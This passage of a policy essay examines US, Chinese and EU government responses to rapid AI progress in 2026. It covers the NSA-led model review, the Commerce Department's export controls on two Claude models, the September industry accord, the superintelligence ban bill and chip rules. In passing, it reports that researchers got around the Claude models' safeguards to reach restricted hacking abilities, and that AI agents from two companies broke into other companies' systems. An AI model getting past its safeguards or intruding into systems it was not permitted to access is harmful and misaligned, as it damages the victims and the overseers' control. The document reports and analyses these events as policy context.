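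The theory fits better if the leading companies benefit together. All of them can afford evaluators, monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers, and lawyers to deal with a new regulator. A small company might not be able to, even if its models were less dangerous. Rules that applied only above a high level of capability would avoid much of this problem. Amodei's proposal to block models at "certain capability thresholds" could work that way, depending on who chose the thresholds.

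The argument for pacing can be right even if the people making it stand to gain. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer were among the scientists who called for the 1974 halt to some DNA experiments. Laboratories observed the halt even though Stanford, Cohen's university, applied for a patent on the two men's method while it was in force. A public funder then turned the scientists' proposals into rules for everyone it funded. OpenAI and Anthropic had no equivalent funder to set rules for them in the summer of 2026, and each could end its own pause whenever it decided it had done enough.

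## What governments did about fast AI progress in 2026

A government can impose the same limit on every company in its territory, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could do when they slowed down. In 2026 the US government mostly chose not to impose one. It set up a voluntary review of the strongest models before release, and opponents of a stricter version argued that it would help China. Officials also used fear of foreign rivals as their legal grounds for forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

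### The review of new models

President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May. R&D World reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had called him to argue that the order's 90-day review of new models would slow American laboratories against China. On 2 June Trump signed an order with a 30-day review. R&D World calls the two versions nearly identical, but according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the earlier draft would have made testing mandatory, so the versions may differ by much more than the length of the review.

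Competition therefore weakened this plan before anyone had tried it, although Musk and Zuckerberg also run companies whose models the government might have reviewed. Their argument is weaker than it sounds. Ninety days is a quarter to half of the 6 to 12 month lead that Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones, but a review would hurt a company's sales more than the country's lead, because the company can train its next model while officials examine the last one.

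The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the director of the National Security Agency to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

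Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement.

People briefed on the framework described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It applies to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible.

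Reviewing a nearly finished model can catch a product that would help criminals. It does much less about accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face attack, and it doesn't limit how fast a company trains.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Chinese laboratories would have had little reason to take part even if it covered them, since it relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. Some experts quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) think the exemption could give Chinese developers an advantage. One of them, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, says the administration seems to fear a few closed AI companies dominating the market more than it fears Chinese competition.

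The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Keeping the tests secret could prevent developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, but the order allows officials to share the results with developers. The secrecy mostly affects the public and the companies that weren't invited, who can't tell what the leading laboratories have agreed to or whether they are doing it.

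### How voluntary the review is

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the events of June help explain why. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

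Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the decision to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and gained access to hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant to restrict. The department's legal grounds included the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

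This was strict control, but officials hadn't planned it. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had explicitly approved it. The source has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the account is right, either the government's review missed the weakness or officials changed their minds about how much it mattered.

On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for future models. The department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

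The government only had to ask OpenAI, which limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners whose names it had shared with the government and postponed the full public launch. Altman said publicly that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". But the government had just shut down the best products of OpenAI's main competitor, so OpenAI had good reason to agree whatever it thought of the request.

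The threat may not hold up in court. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the courts decide that the department exceeded its powers, future requests will be easier to refuse.

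### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of several AI companies, including Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the results. The companies also promised to try to stop their AI from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

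Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text says it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Some companies were already doing some of what they promised. Amodei, standing with the president, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The accord's weakness is that each company appears free to decide how strict its own controls are. An auditor could still help if it published its findings, because companies would then know more about one another's precautions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger.

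Pressure for the accord came mainly from inside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and an election was five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. There were also domestic reasons to regulate lightly. AI investment was lifting the stock market, and Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

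On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Trump said it would coordinate federal work to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It will also consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Coordination could help because several agencies share responsibility for the model reviews, but the task force may have to choose between keeping the lead and protecting the public.

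Trump's statements about AI that autumn were mixed. In mid-September he called fears about AI a hoax. On the day of the accord he said he would "never stifle" the technology. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

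These statements are compatible if Trump accepts only limits that barely reduce the United States' lead. But his reasoning about the lead makes it hard to see when he would accept stricter limits. In May, opponents of the 90-day review persuaded him by warning of losing ground to China. In September, asked about cooperating with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" He thus treated a small lead as a reason not to slow down and a large lead as a reason not to negotiate. In 1946, American officials who expected a long atomic monopoly also saw little urgency in negotiating.

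### A standards body or a ban

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed controlling AI through a standards body, which would not depend on the president's mood. Such bodies agree on common tests and safeguards, and can update them faster than a legislature can amend a law. If every leading developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose ground by meeting it. But standards bind a company only when a law, a customer or an insurer requires them, so the proposal's strength would depend mostly on who made companies take part.

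Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter plan in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and less capable systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The list of precursors is the bill's main strength, because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after a company had built the dangerous system. The list is also the bill's main problem, because it may cover abilities that ordinary products already have. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

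The bill also faces the usual objection that Congress can't pause development in China. Its supporters can answer that the United States would negotiate from a stronger position if it had already stopped. That is plausible if Chinese leaders fear superintelligence as much as they want it, but otherwise stopping first would be risky.

Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that his priority for the next Congress would be a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In December, Sanders was still calling for a pause and a full ban.

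### Talks between the United States and China

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. The two governments agreed to open a channel for handling AI incidents, and the American side also announced a regular dialogue on AI. The channel requires very little of either country. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, officials could explain what had happened before anyone treated it as an attack. The channel works only if the country responsible learns of the incident in time and is willing to admit it.

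The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Three different accounts of that meeting came out:

- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details.
- China's official account included the principle that AI should always remain under human control.
- The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

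Bessent's version is the most specific, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese principle is in writing, but it is so general that almost any military system with a human supervisor could satisfy it.

Neither government has announced any way to check what the other is doing. Verifying Bessent's version would be especially difficult, because each side would have to know what happens inside the other's command posts to tell whether a person is making decisions or just approving a computer's recommendations. Violations of a spoken agreement about "guardrails" would also be harder to prove than violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had a precise text that defectors' evidence later showed the Soviet Union had broken.

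The talks have some value because the two countries most capable of building advanced AI have accepted that they share a problem, and a working incident channel could build some of the trust that an agreement on limits would need. So far, though, rivalry has led them to plan talks about control more than control itself.

### Chips and the American lead

In the same month as the Shenzhen talks, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. American rules already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could rent time on them in data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires an export licence for advanced chips if they are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

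The effect could be large. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres. Moonshot has an incentive to exaggerate the damage if it hopes to get the rule changed, but also to understate it to investors. In early December Congress was considering even stricter controls.

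Supporters of chip controls, including Amodei, argue that a longer lead gives American companies more time for safety. If the rule delayed Chinese laboratories by another six months, American companies could spend six more months on safeguards without falling behind them. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the rule doesn't require American companies to use the extra time for safety, and a company worried about its American competitors may not be able to.

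Opponents argue that the controls deepen the rivalry. They give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which Washington could not then restrict, and they make Chinese leaders less likely to believe that American proposals for mutual restraint are sincere. The two-team formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, shows how both sides could be partly right:

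| | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Longer lead, same enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Longer lead, more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that controls make the leader safer if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does, and less safe if it doesn't. Nobody can measure enmity between governments precisely enough to know which case applies.

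There is some evidence that restricting access to AI can turn even friendly countries into competitors. Sobhan reports that when the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

### The European Union's timetable

The European Union's plan for control, the AI Act, became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under the original timetable, most of the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, were to start on 2 August 2026.

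In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on European companies and make them more competitive. Competitiveness was only part of the reason, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Enforcing the rules without those standards would have cost companies money without making people much safer.

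The proposal also did not change the part of the law that matters most for a fast takeoff. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act gave the Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine companies that break these rules. The Act affected European competitiveness mainly through its rules for companies that use AI. Few of the companies that build the most capable models are European, which probably made it easier to retain strict rules for those developers.

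### Which measures are binding

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models also apply to American developers that offer their models there. The rules require precautions but don't set a maximum speed for development.

In the United States, the new chip rule binds exporters. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department also have force, because the department has threatened to restore the controls if the company breaks its promises. Companies can legally ignore both the model review and the September accord, and the agreements with China contain no penalties. The two federal measures with force both rest on export law, which is meant to keep technology away from foreign adversaries. Neither requires an American company to train its next model more slowly.
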